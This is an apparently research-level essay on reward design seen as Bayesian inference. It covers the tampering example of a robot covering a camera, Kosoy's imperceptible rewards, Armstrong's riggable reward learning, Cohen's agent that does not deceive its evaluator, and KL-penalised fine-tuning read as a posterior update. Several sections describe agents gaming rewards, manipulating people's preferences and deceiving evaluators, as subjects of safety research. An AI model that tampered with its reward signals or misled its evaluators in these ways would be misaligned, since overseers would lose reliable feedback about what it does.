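| Leaves the room alone | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cleans the room | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Covers the camera | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Under the fixed table, the robot earns more reward by covering the camera than by cleaning. This would be true even if it could make the room spotless, because the camera would still misread one clean room in ten and the average reward for cleaning would be only 0.75.

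The Bayesian argument justifies only the full conditional expectation. The table approximates it when the camera works as it did when the owner tested it and the room is about as likely to be clean as she assumed. Allowing for a small chance of tampering hardly helps. If the owner sees only the readings and thinks the robot covers the camera 1% of the time, a "clean" reading is still worth 0.81, and a robot that always covers the camera receives 0.81 every time.

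*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar case in a small simulated world, where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its camera's view by visiting a certain tile. It gets the highest observed reward by filling the whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The agent has some reason to leave its camera alone, since it needs to see where it is going, but it loses that reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

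One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history. If some fixed sequence of steps reliably does the task, the agent can't game a reward given only for that sequence. But such a reward would be useless in most cases, because anyone who knew the sequence could program it directly. The other remedy, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* credits to Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Such a reward isn't a behavioural loss, since it depends on what is inside the agent.

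Belief-based rewards come close to R(h), but only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Suppose the robot stores its belief as a pair of numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means that the room is 90% likely to be clean. If further training reverses the order of the pair, the same reward function will reward the robot for believing that the room is dirty. The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the robot has done the task, because a summary of the history can't contain information that the history lacks.

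### Rewards that nobody perceives

Even when R(h) is calculated exactly, the replacement preserves expected utility but not Bayesian regret, as Kosoy (2019) shows in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. This is a problem for an agent that has to learn about its environment. Regret is how much worse an agent does than a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start, and Bayesian regret averages this over the prior. Researchers use Bayesian regret to judge whether an agent learns, because in a learnable problem the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the agent is given longer to learn.

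Suppose the robot has two disinfectants and uses one each night. One kills a microbe and the other does nothing, each is equally likely to be the effective one, and no one could ever detect whether the microbe is dead. If a night with the microbe dead has a utility of 1 and any other night has a utility of 0, every policy has an expected total utility of 50 over 100 nights. A reference agent that knew which disinfectant worked would get 100, so the expected regret is 50, and it keeps growing by half a unit per night however long the robot runs. Replacing the utility with its conditional expectation gives every night a value of 0.5 whichever disinfectant the robot uses, so the reference agent also gets 50 and the regret is zero.

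The regret vanishes because the replacement changes what the reference agent can earn. As Kosoy explains, the reference agent now knows how the environment behaves but collects a reward calculated as if it didn't know this. Someone who checked only the regret on the observable reward would conclude that the robot had nothing left to learn, even though it uses the wrong disinfectant half the time. The replacement is sound for choosing the best policy under a given prior, but misleading as a test of whether an agent will learn to do well in its actual environment.

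The disinfectant problem is unlearnable even though nothing irreversible can happen in it. Kosoy's remedy is to restrict which rewards are allowed. Ordinary models attach rewards to states that are only labels, so two states can differ in reward without differing in anything else. Kosoy instead defines a state by the probabilities of all the observations that would follow from every possible course of action. Two states that no experiment could tell apart then count as one state and must have the same reward. For the same reason, a mixture of two states must have the average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between them. (The reward must also vary continuously with these probabilities.)

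Kosoy proves that a reward meets these conditions exactly when some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is right on average. Running the experiment may do harm. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box and can check them only by opening a shutter, which sends the machinery into chaotic motion and ruins the work.

The owner can make the camera's score an unbiased estimate of whether the room is clean by scoring a "clean" reading as 1.14 and the other reading as −0.29. The average score is then 1 when the room is clean and 0 when it isn't, whatever the prior. A robot that cleans would score 0.9 on average, which corrects the low reward in the fixed table. But these scores still depend on a working camera, and a robot that covers the lens would now score 1.14 every time.

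They also assume that the owner knows how accurate the camera is, which she can't learn from the readings alone. A room that is clean half the time, with the camera above, gives 55% "clean" readings. So does a room that is clean only 20% of the time, with a camera that reads "clean" for 95% of clean rooms and 45% of dirty ones. After a "clean" reading, the probability that the room is clean is 0.82 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, but if each day is independent of the others, no number of readings will tell her which case she is in. She needs another test, such as an occasional inspection by hand.

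Kosoy derives a limit on the regret when such experiments are available. The method draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, runs an experiment to measure the reward, and repeats. The proof also assumes that the expected duration of the experiment has a fixed limit and that the environment contains no traps, which are actions that cause irreversible long-term losses. The agent must also be able to see which state it is in, even if it doesn't know what the state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see the colours at once, but it has to weigh some balls to find out which metal is heavier.

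The condition about traps is restrictive because an agent's own destruction is usually a trap. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet. The benefit of the sacrifice comes after the robot's observations have ended, so the robot cannot measure it in any later experiment. One could drop the learnability requirement and ask only for the best policy under the prior. This would allow unobservable rewards again, but it guarantees nothing about any particular environment, and finding that policy is computationally intractable.

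### Influencing how an agent learns its reward

So far the owner has known what she values and lacked only information about the room. Sometimes the robot must also learn what she values, for instance by asking her. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that an agent in this position has a motive to manipulate the learning process, because its present values conflict with learning new ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the argument precise for agents that learn a reward function while maximising it.

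They treat a learning process as a rule that gives each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, and they distinguish two properties that such a rule can have. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but can't change it. In symbols, for every reward function R and history h,

P(R | h) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

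This has the same form as the reward for a clean room, with an unknown reward function in place of an unknown state. The weaker property is being unriggable, which means that the agent expects to end up with the same average reward function whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child chooses between becoming a banker, which gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor, which gives 1. The child adopts whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child effectively picks its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1. But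 it would do better by asking the father in either case (10 against 9 if banking is the right career, 1 against 0 if medicine is). Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent into a guaranteed loss of this kind.

They also trained agents on a small grid containing money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asked neither parent treated both careers as equally likely to be right. A second, "counterfactual" agent used the reward function it would have learnt by following a fixed default policy, here walking straight to the mother. The table shows both agents' scores, based on what the mother would have said.

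| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it can already predict, because only an answer it has received counts. It does worse in the second row, where it can predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them and walks to the money, which it values at half of 10 until someone answers.

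The counterfactual agent has no such incentive, because nothing it does affects what it would have learnt under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare the reward to a message in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever somebody will write there in an hour can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. However, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want this protection must give up an easy way to correct mistakes.

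### Whether a Bayesian can shift its own beliefs

A natural reply to Armstrong is that a proper Bayesian can't choose an action expecting it to push her beliefs in a particular direction. Before she looks at evidence, her expected posterior must equal her prior, a rule known as conservation of expected evidence. The camera example satisfies this rule, since the average posterior is 0.5 if the robot leaves the lens alone, and the posterior is certain to be 0.5 if the robot covers it.

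In the discussion of Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah defended assistance games, in which a person knows the true reward function and an agent has to infer it from her behaviour while helping her. The true function is fixed from the start of the game, so the best policy must be consistent with Bayesian learning about it. Shah argued that rigging appears when designers build one system to estimate the reward and another to act, and the acting system has information that the estimating system lacks. This is a fair explanation of what went wrong with the agent that avoided its parents.

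Armstrong answers that everything depends on the assumption linking what people do to what they want. Suppose a cleaning robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the windows washed weekly or monthly, monthly is easier, and she always answers "monthly" if the robot asks, "Monthly is enough, isn't it?" A robot could use this question to rig a separate estimator that takes every answer at face value. A Bayesian robot that understands leading questions gives "monthly" the same likelihood under both hypotheses, so it would learn nothing from the answer and has no reason to ask. But a third robot might assume that people always know and report what they want. To explain why her answer depends on the wording, it has to conclude that she wants monthly washing if somebody asks in that way. It then asks the leading question and washes monthly. Asking doesn't change the robot's beliefs, because it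 was already certain what she would want after hearing the question.

In Armstrong's example, an agent forces heroin on a person who would have refused it beforehand but might then ask for more. If the agent assumed people are rational, it could count this as a preference worth creating and then satisfying. Shah agrees that inference from this assumption would go badly wrong. He claims only that the best policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to that game's own prior. On this reading, the two positions are compatible. Conservation of expected evidence rules out one kind of manipulation, and preventing other kinds depends on whether the likelihood describes people correctly.

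Conservation on average is also too weak by itself. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and that aims to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it aims to lose, but it can't choose its side. Either way, the probability that its goal will be a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent does best by reversing its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This example doesn't refute Shah's argument, which requires the true reward to be a fact that the agent's actions can't alter. That stronger property is called being uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues show that the two properties coincide in expectation if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

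Preferences do not always fit that requirement. A patient's consent can change what a doctor should do, and people come to like foods they once refused. Forbidding an agent to affect anyone's preferences would prevent it from offering advice, but without any restriction it could pressure people into stating whichever preferences were easiest to satisfy. Someone has to decide which influences are legitimate, because probability theory cannot determine this.

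### Maximising the utility of the true state

The law of total expectation uses a single probability distribution both to calculate the reward and to forecast it. If a person gives the reward, she uses her beliefs and the agent uses its own, and these may differ. The owner who doesn't know that her robot can cover the camera will give a reward of 0.82 for a "clean" reading, while the robot can predict that she is wrong. The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's judgements of a system's behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Davis Foote, Stuart Russell and others, proves that deception is one of two ways this method can fail when the human evaluators see only part of what happens.

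In *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, Cohen proposes an agent that treats its rewards as evidence rather than trying to maximise them. The agent and a human evaluator both see every action, observation and reward. The agent assumes that the evaluator has a utility function over states of the world, starts with a prior over those states, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. It also assumes that she produces each reward by sampling a possible sequence of states from her posterior and reporting its utility. The agent is uncertain about her prior and utility function, and learns about both from the rewards. It then uses its own beliefs to choose the policy that maximises the expected utility of the true sequence of states.

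A simple case shows why rewards are still useful to such an agent. Suppose it can move to any state numbered from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds, and the evaluator's utility is equally likely to be the sum of the numbers of the states visited or minus that sum. Choosing the same state in both rounds has an expected utility of 0. The agent does better by moving to 5 first and looking at the reward. If the reward is negative, the agent then goes to 0 for a total of −5, and if it is positive, the agent goes to 10 for a total of 15, so the expected utility is 5.

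Cohen conjectures that the agent will not try to deceive the evaluator, because fooling her would raise the reward without improving the true state. It would also make her rewards less informative about her utility function, since they would be based on a situation the agent is not in. In an example from the discussion of the post, the agent can reach a state that looks like the best one, with a utility of 10, but has a true utility of −1. The evaluator thinks the trick is unlikely and is 80% sure she is looking at the good state, so the average reward is 7.8. An agent that maximised reward would choose the trick, while Cohen's agent counts it as −1 and avoids it.

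The conjecture is unproven, and readers raised several objections. One asked how the agent could deceive an evaluator who sees everything it sees. Cohen answered that a person's past can leave her with odd convictions, such as that somebody is very unlikely to have faked all her observations, and that an agent could exploit these without hiding anything. Another reader doubted that a claim about deception means much without an agreed definition of deception, and thought the evaluator was just as vaguely defined. Cohen replied that the evaluator can be an actual person who enters numbers at a computer, and that the design never uses the concept of deception. A poor definition of deception would spoil the argument for the conjecture but would not change how the agent behaves.

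The objection about incentives is more serious. A rational evaluator who disagrees with the agent about the state of the world should not report her utility honestly. She would do better to choose rewards that lead the agent to act as she thinks best, and the agent's model of her would then be false. Cohen accepts this, and doubts that there is always a pair of strategies in which each side responds optimally to true beliefs about the other. He advises human evaluators to report honestly anyway and not to assume that they know something the agent doesn't.

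That advice asks people to behave as they do in the model. Cohen acknowledges that they can't do so exactly, since nobody can write down her utility function and sample from her posterior. If an evaluator gives high marks when she is tired, or because the agent flatters her, the agent will misread those marks as evidence about what she values. The agent avoids the fixed table's error of treating the reading as what matters, but Armstrong's objection still applies because the agent needs a correct account of how a person's rewards depend on what she wants.

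## Deriving a reward objective as an update on an existing policy

The owner of the cleaning robot needed a probability model of the room before she could calculate a reward. Developers who fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) start instead with a policy, the model itself, which already gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. They want to shift probability towards better answers, usually by maximising the average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising this objective amounts to an approximate Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior.

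Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) for the probability under the model in training, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

J(π) = sum over y of π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where

KL(π, π₀) = sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for the penalty: the reward usually comes from a model of human judgements, and a policy that maximised it alone might exploit that model's errors. Korbak and colleagues look for a reason in probability theory.

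Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. It gives a vague answer with probability 0.7, a correct answer with probability 0.2, and a correct answer with an explanation with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the unchanged model scores 0.4, its average reward. Always giving the explained answer earns a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 10, or about 2.3, for a total of about −0.3. The best policy lies between these two.

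### Deriving the best policy

To find it, rewrite each reward as β × log exp(r(y)/β) and combine it with the penalty:

J(π) = −β × sum over y of π(y) × log( π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The expression π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one. Call its sum over all answers Z, and divide by it:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z × π\*(y) into the objective gives

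J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, the original distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves the same identity for policies that take several steps. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives π\* with calculus instead, by setting the objective's slope to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to one.

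In the example with β = 1, the three products are 0.7, 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the second row of the table.

| Policy | Vague | Correct | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The policy in the second row scores log 1.98, or 0.68, which is higher than both 0.4 and −0.3. The formula has the form of loss-based updating, with minus the reward as the loss and 1/β as the learning rate.

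### Why reward alone gives no posterior

Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward, and the best policy always gives the explained answer, whether that answer's prior probability was 0.1 or one in a billion. Under Bayes' theorem, by contrast, if every hypothesis gives the evidence a probability above zero, every answer that had some prior probability keeps some afterwards, and the ratio between two posterior probabilities depends on the ratio between the priors.

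Korbak and colleagues call this outcome "distribution collapse" and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and flawed reward functions. Solving both would not prevent it, because an objective based only on reward penalises any probability placed on an answer that isn't the best. They cite reports of less fluent and less varied output after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation and code.

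Removing the penalty is also different from making it very small. Suppose an image model draws a cat in 20% of its pictures, and the reward is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise. As β goes to zero, the best policy approaches the original model's distribution conditioned on drawing a cat, which keeps all the variety of its cat pictures. With no penalty, a model that drew the same cat every time would be just as good, because the objective doesn't depend on how probability is divided among equally rewarded pictures.

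### What the evidence would be

To turn the formula for π\* into Bayes' theorem, we need an event whose probability given answer y is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and introduce an "optimality variable", a yes/no event with probability exp(r(y)). The rewards must then be zero or negative, because no probability exceeds one. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of the event 14%, 37% and 100%. This doesn't change π\*, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

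The event could be an evaluator's approval. Out of 1,000 answers from the original model, she would approve about 95 of the 700 vague ones, 74 of the 200 correct ones and all 100 explained ones. The proportions of vague, correct and explained answers among those approved are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, the same as under the best policy for β = 1. Fine-tuning aims to produce approved answers without generating the rejected ones.

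This construction is an example of control as inference, in which one assumes that an agent acted optimally and then infers what it probably did. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997. Korbak and colleagues show that, for any policy π, the logarithm of the overall probability of approval is at least the average reward under π minus KL(π, π₀). Maximising this lower bound is variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. With β = 1, the bound is the fine-tuning objective.

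A real evaluator need not approve answers at these rates. Suppose she approves 50% of vague answers, 75% of correct ones and 100% of explained ones. The posterior given her approval is then 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. Training on rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 moves the model much further than this evidence justifies. The objective is still well defined, and its best policy is still π\*, but calling π\* a posterior would give no further reason to choose these rewards.

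A designer can make the likelihood genuine by starting with a probability and deriving the reward from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which studies whether fine-tuned models still behave like predictors of text, suggests asking people for the probability that an output has some yes/no property and using its logarithm as the reward. If this isn't possible, it recommends at least keeping the reward within fixed limits, which also limits the size of the update. With rewards between 0 and 2 and β = 1, the update can change the odds between two answers by at most a factor of 7.4. Korbak and colleagues also mention absolute rules, such as never swearing. The likelihood is then 0 for an answer that breaks the rule and 1 for any other, so the remaining answers keep their relative probabilities.

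The value of β needs a justification too. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each approval probability, as if two evaluators had independently approved the same answer. If the score comes from a single reward model, this counts one judgement twice and exaggerates the evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on choosing parameters like β. It also doesn't yet explain the empirical finding, which they cite, that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

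Even when the approval rate is correct, it can be unclear what the model has conditioned on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a reward for helpfulness fits text by an AI pretending to be helpful as well as it fits text by a helpful AI. Similarly, a reward for pictures that people find beautiful could favour beautiful scenes or whatever one particular rater likes. The outputs that earned high rewards in training may not distinguish between these possibilities, and the model's behaviour on new prompts could depend on which one it learnt.

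### Whose prior the original model expresses

The 0.7 in the example is how often the original model gives the vague answer, which need not match how likely anyone thinks that answer is to be right. Training on text makes a model's probabilities follow what people write, including their common mistakes. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, developers have usually already fine-tuned the original model in this objective on example answers, so its probabilities also reflect their choice of examples.

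If the approval rates are a genuine likelihood, π\* is the probability that the original model gave a certain answer, given that the evaluator approved it, though most users would rather know which answer is best. In McAlinn and Takanashi's terms, π\* is then a belief about the original model's output. Without a genuine likelihood, it is only a decision posterior, a set of weights for choosing an answer at random.

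This matters most for good answers that the original model rarely gives. If π₀(y) is zero, the best policy never gives y, whatever its reward. Suppose a fourth answer had a reward of 10 and the original model gave it once in a million attempts. With β = 1, the best policy would give it only about 1% of the time. That would be sensible if the low prior meant that the answer was probably wrong, but if it only meant that few people write such answers, the penalty would hold back an improvement. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that, under a strong penalty, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce.

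### Reaching the target by training or by sampling

Korbak and colleagues divide the problem into choosing a target distribution and approximating it. A developer can fail at the first step by using a reward that poorly represents what people want, or at the second by training a model that ends up far from π\*.

The objective penalizes dropping an answer less than it penalizes other approximation errors. KL(π, π\*) averages over the answers that the trained model gives, so an answer it has dropped contributes nothing to the sum. If the model in the example never gave the vague answer and kept the other two in proportion, its score would fall only from 0.68 to 0.25, although π\* gives the vague answer 35% of the time. The reverse divergence, KL(π\*, π), would be infinite. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses this asymmetry to explain why fine-tuned models often settle on a narrow range of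 answers, which a model that reached π\* would not do.

Some methods do minimise the reverse divergence, including Generative Distributional Control. Korbak and colleagues report that it gets results comparable with those of the standard method, penalised reward maximisation, although it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the standard method succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2023), treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of the broader family of methods that approach a target distribution.

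Someone who knows the target can also sample from it without training the model. The simplest way is to discard answers that the evaluator rejects, as in the 1,000-answer example. Hwang and colleagues apply a more efficient version to agents built on commercial models whose weights they can't change. They run several copies of an agent in parallel and use a small trained network to predict how much reward each copy will earn. They periodically drop the copies with low predictions and duplicate those with high ones. With enough copies and accurate predictions, the results approach a sample from π\*.

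Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. It beat methods based on prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. They wanted one good run from each attempt, so they propose keeping the run with the highest reward, or the highest weight when the reward is unavailable. This is a sensible way to complete a task, but it doesn't produce a sample from the posterior, so the results are better evidence about the search method than about the Bayesian target.

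Sampling whole runs also creates a bias toward risk that doesn't arise with single answers. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the original model chooses each option half the time. Both options have the same average reward, so an agent that controls only its own choices should leave those probabilities unchanged. But multiplying the probability of each complete run by exp(reward) raises the gamble's share to 61%, because lucky runs get so much extra weight. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the policy, so their target has this bias. This is harmless when one can rerun a simulation and keep the lucky result, but an agent that acts only once would take too many risks.

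### What developers do with the penalty

For a time, the evidence suggested that the explicit penalty mattered little. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses a 2022 study in which Gao and colleagues compared the penalty with early stopping, which ends training once the model has moved a certain KL distance from the original. At the same distance, the penalty gave a higher learnt reward but no higher true reward. The paper takes this to mean that some limit on the KL divergence may be enough, explicit or not. It adds that the proof about π\* doesn't cover early stopping, and that the difference in learnt reward shows that the two methods produce different policies.

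More recent practice varies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, keeps the penalty in GRPO and corrects a biased estimate of it that had made training unstable. Its developers found that different subjects need penalties of different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics that its developers trained without the penalty because the original model and the new one would not both fit in the memory of their two processors.

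*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence for another purpose. The developers first train separate experts with GRPO, then train a single model to minimise its KL divergence from them. The experts are the target in this last stage, so the developers don't need to derive a target from a reward.

Experiments that remove the penalty have had mixed results:

- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that GRPO raised a small model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it.
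- In *APO* (2025), a model for images and text learnt to reason faster without the penalty, but its performance later declined. The version with the penalty kept improving and did better on general benchmarks.
- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO got worse over the course of training without a KL penalty when rewards were rare. These models started from scratch, however, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data, so it did not represent a prior.

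These results weaken the claim that reward maximisation needs a KL penalty to avoid degenerating. A checker for mathematics answers makes fewer mistakes than a model of human approval, so developers have less reason to fear that a policy will exploit its mistakes. But Korbak and colleagues were mainly concerned about the variety of a model's answers, which benchmark accuracy reveals little about. *APO* also suggests that training without the penalty can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

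Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the original model in it with the latest one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why this may help. They construct a problem in which the original model gives the best answer at least one-sixth of the time. Gradient training first makes that answer exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises throughout, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty for leaving the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare. For any β, the target π\* gives the best answer at least as much probability as the original model did, so a developer who stopped training while that answer was rare would not have an approximate posterior.

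Replacing the reference model avoids the detour for several widely used families of methods, at least in the simplified models that Huang and colleagues analyse, but it changes the Bayesian interpretation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes one such step, which multiplies the current policy by the exponential of a scaled reward and normalises the result. In the three-answer example, a step with β = 1 gives 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. Using these as the prior for a second identical step gives 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71, the same as a single step with β = 0.5. If the reward function hasn't changed, the second step counts the same evidence again. With enough steps, the original prior stops mattering and all the probability goes to the explained answer, as it does under reward alone.

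If each stage reached its target exactly, training in i stages, each with the latest model as its reference, would be equivalent to a single stage with the original reference and β divided by i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares these two schedules and finds that replacing the reference works better. It attributes the advantage to staying near policies for which the reward model is still accurate. The derivation of π\* can't explain the difference, since the two schedules have the same targets.

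### The success of these losses as a match to human biases

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation for why such objectives work. It begins with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. For example, someone might take a certain $60 over an 80% chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $80 on average. In this account, people compare an outcome with a reference point, and a loss typically matters more to them than a gain of the same size.

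The formula for π\* also appears in this account. Rearranging it gives

r(y) = β × log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

so the change in an answer's probability implies a reward for it, up to a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation to train a model on pairs of answers without first building a reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO and a common form of policy training both treat the implied reward as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and pass it through a curve with some of the features of human judgement. They call such objectives human-aware losses and credit part of their success to this resemblance.

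"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares two human-aware losses with two others on seven models of between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. The paper also introduces a loss, KTO, that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of between 1 and 30 billion parameters.

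This evidence for the psychological explanation is suggestive at best. The four losses differ in many ways besides their resemblance to human judgement, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether this resemblance helps. They also find that no human-aware loss is best in every setting. Even if the explanation is right, it concerns how people perceive answers, so a loss that matches a rater's biases could raise her approval without giving her better answers.

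One of their results does count against the idea that these methods succeed because their likelihoods are accurate. A version of policy training gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, and limited movement away from the original model by clipping changes in probability, without an explicit KL penalty. It performed as well as DPO on all the models except the largest. If these rewards were log-likelihoods, they would mean that every preferred answer is better supported than every rejected one by the same factor, whether the rater found the choice obvious or chose almost at random.

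## Treating the written reward as evidence of what is wanted

Fine-tuning takes its reward function as given, but the designer who wrote it may have made a mistake. She usually has a few situations in mind and checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in those. Then the system is used in a situation she never thought about. Researchers call the function she wrote the proxy reward, and the function that expresses what she wants the true reward.

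*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote, the proxy, as evidence about the true reward. For example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that there might be lava, so her proxy gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises the proxy may drive into it.

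### From the proxy to a posterior

In this model a route has features, such as its number of steps and of grass cells, and a reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is more likely to write a proxy the better it works, by her true weights, in the environment she had in mind:

P(proxy | w) = exp(β × V(proxy, w)) / Z(w)

Here w is the list of true weights, and V(proxy, w) is the average true reward a robot earns by following the proxy in the design environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The normalising term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy she could have written. Combining this likelihood with a prior over w gives the posterior.

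In an invented example, a robot can reach its target in four steps, two of them on grass, or in six steps on dirt. Each step is worth −1 point. There is a 50% chance that the designer minds grass, and if she does, each grass cell is worth −2 points to her.

| | True reward, grass route | True reward, dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| She minds grass | −8 | −6 |
| She doesn't mind grass | −4 | −6 |

She can write a proxy with a grass penalty, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one without, which sends it over the grass. With β = 1, she includes the penalty with probability exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−8)), or 88%, if she minds grass, and 12% if she doesn't. A robot that receives the proxy with the penalty should therefore be 88% sure that she minds. The normalising term compares the dirt route with the grass route. Without it, the robot would learn nothing, because the dirt route is worth −6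 whether or not she minds grass.

Z(w) has only two terms here. A real designer could choose any combination of weights, so the sum becomes an integral, and evaluating the integrand at each point means solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Many Bayesian methods avoid calculating a normalising constant because it is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. Z(w) depends on the hypothesis, so it doesn't cancel, and statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

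Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of proxies, plans a route for each and adds up the results. The second replaces the alternative proxies with all the routes the robot could have taken. This second method amounts to running the proxy in the design environment, treating the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and inferring her reward from those demonstrations. Greater trust in the designer corresponds to a larger β.

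### Tests with forgotten lava

They tested the idea on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simplest test, the robot could recognise lava, but its designer had never had to choose a sensible weight for it. Another test imitated reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both tests, a robot that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously entered lava less often than one that treated the proxy as the true reward.

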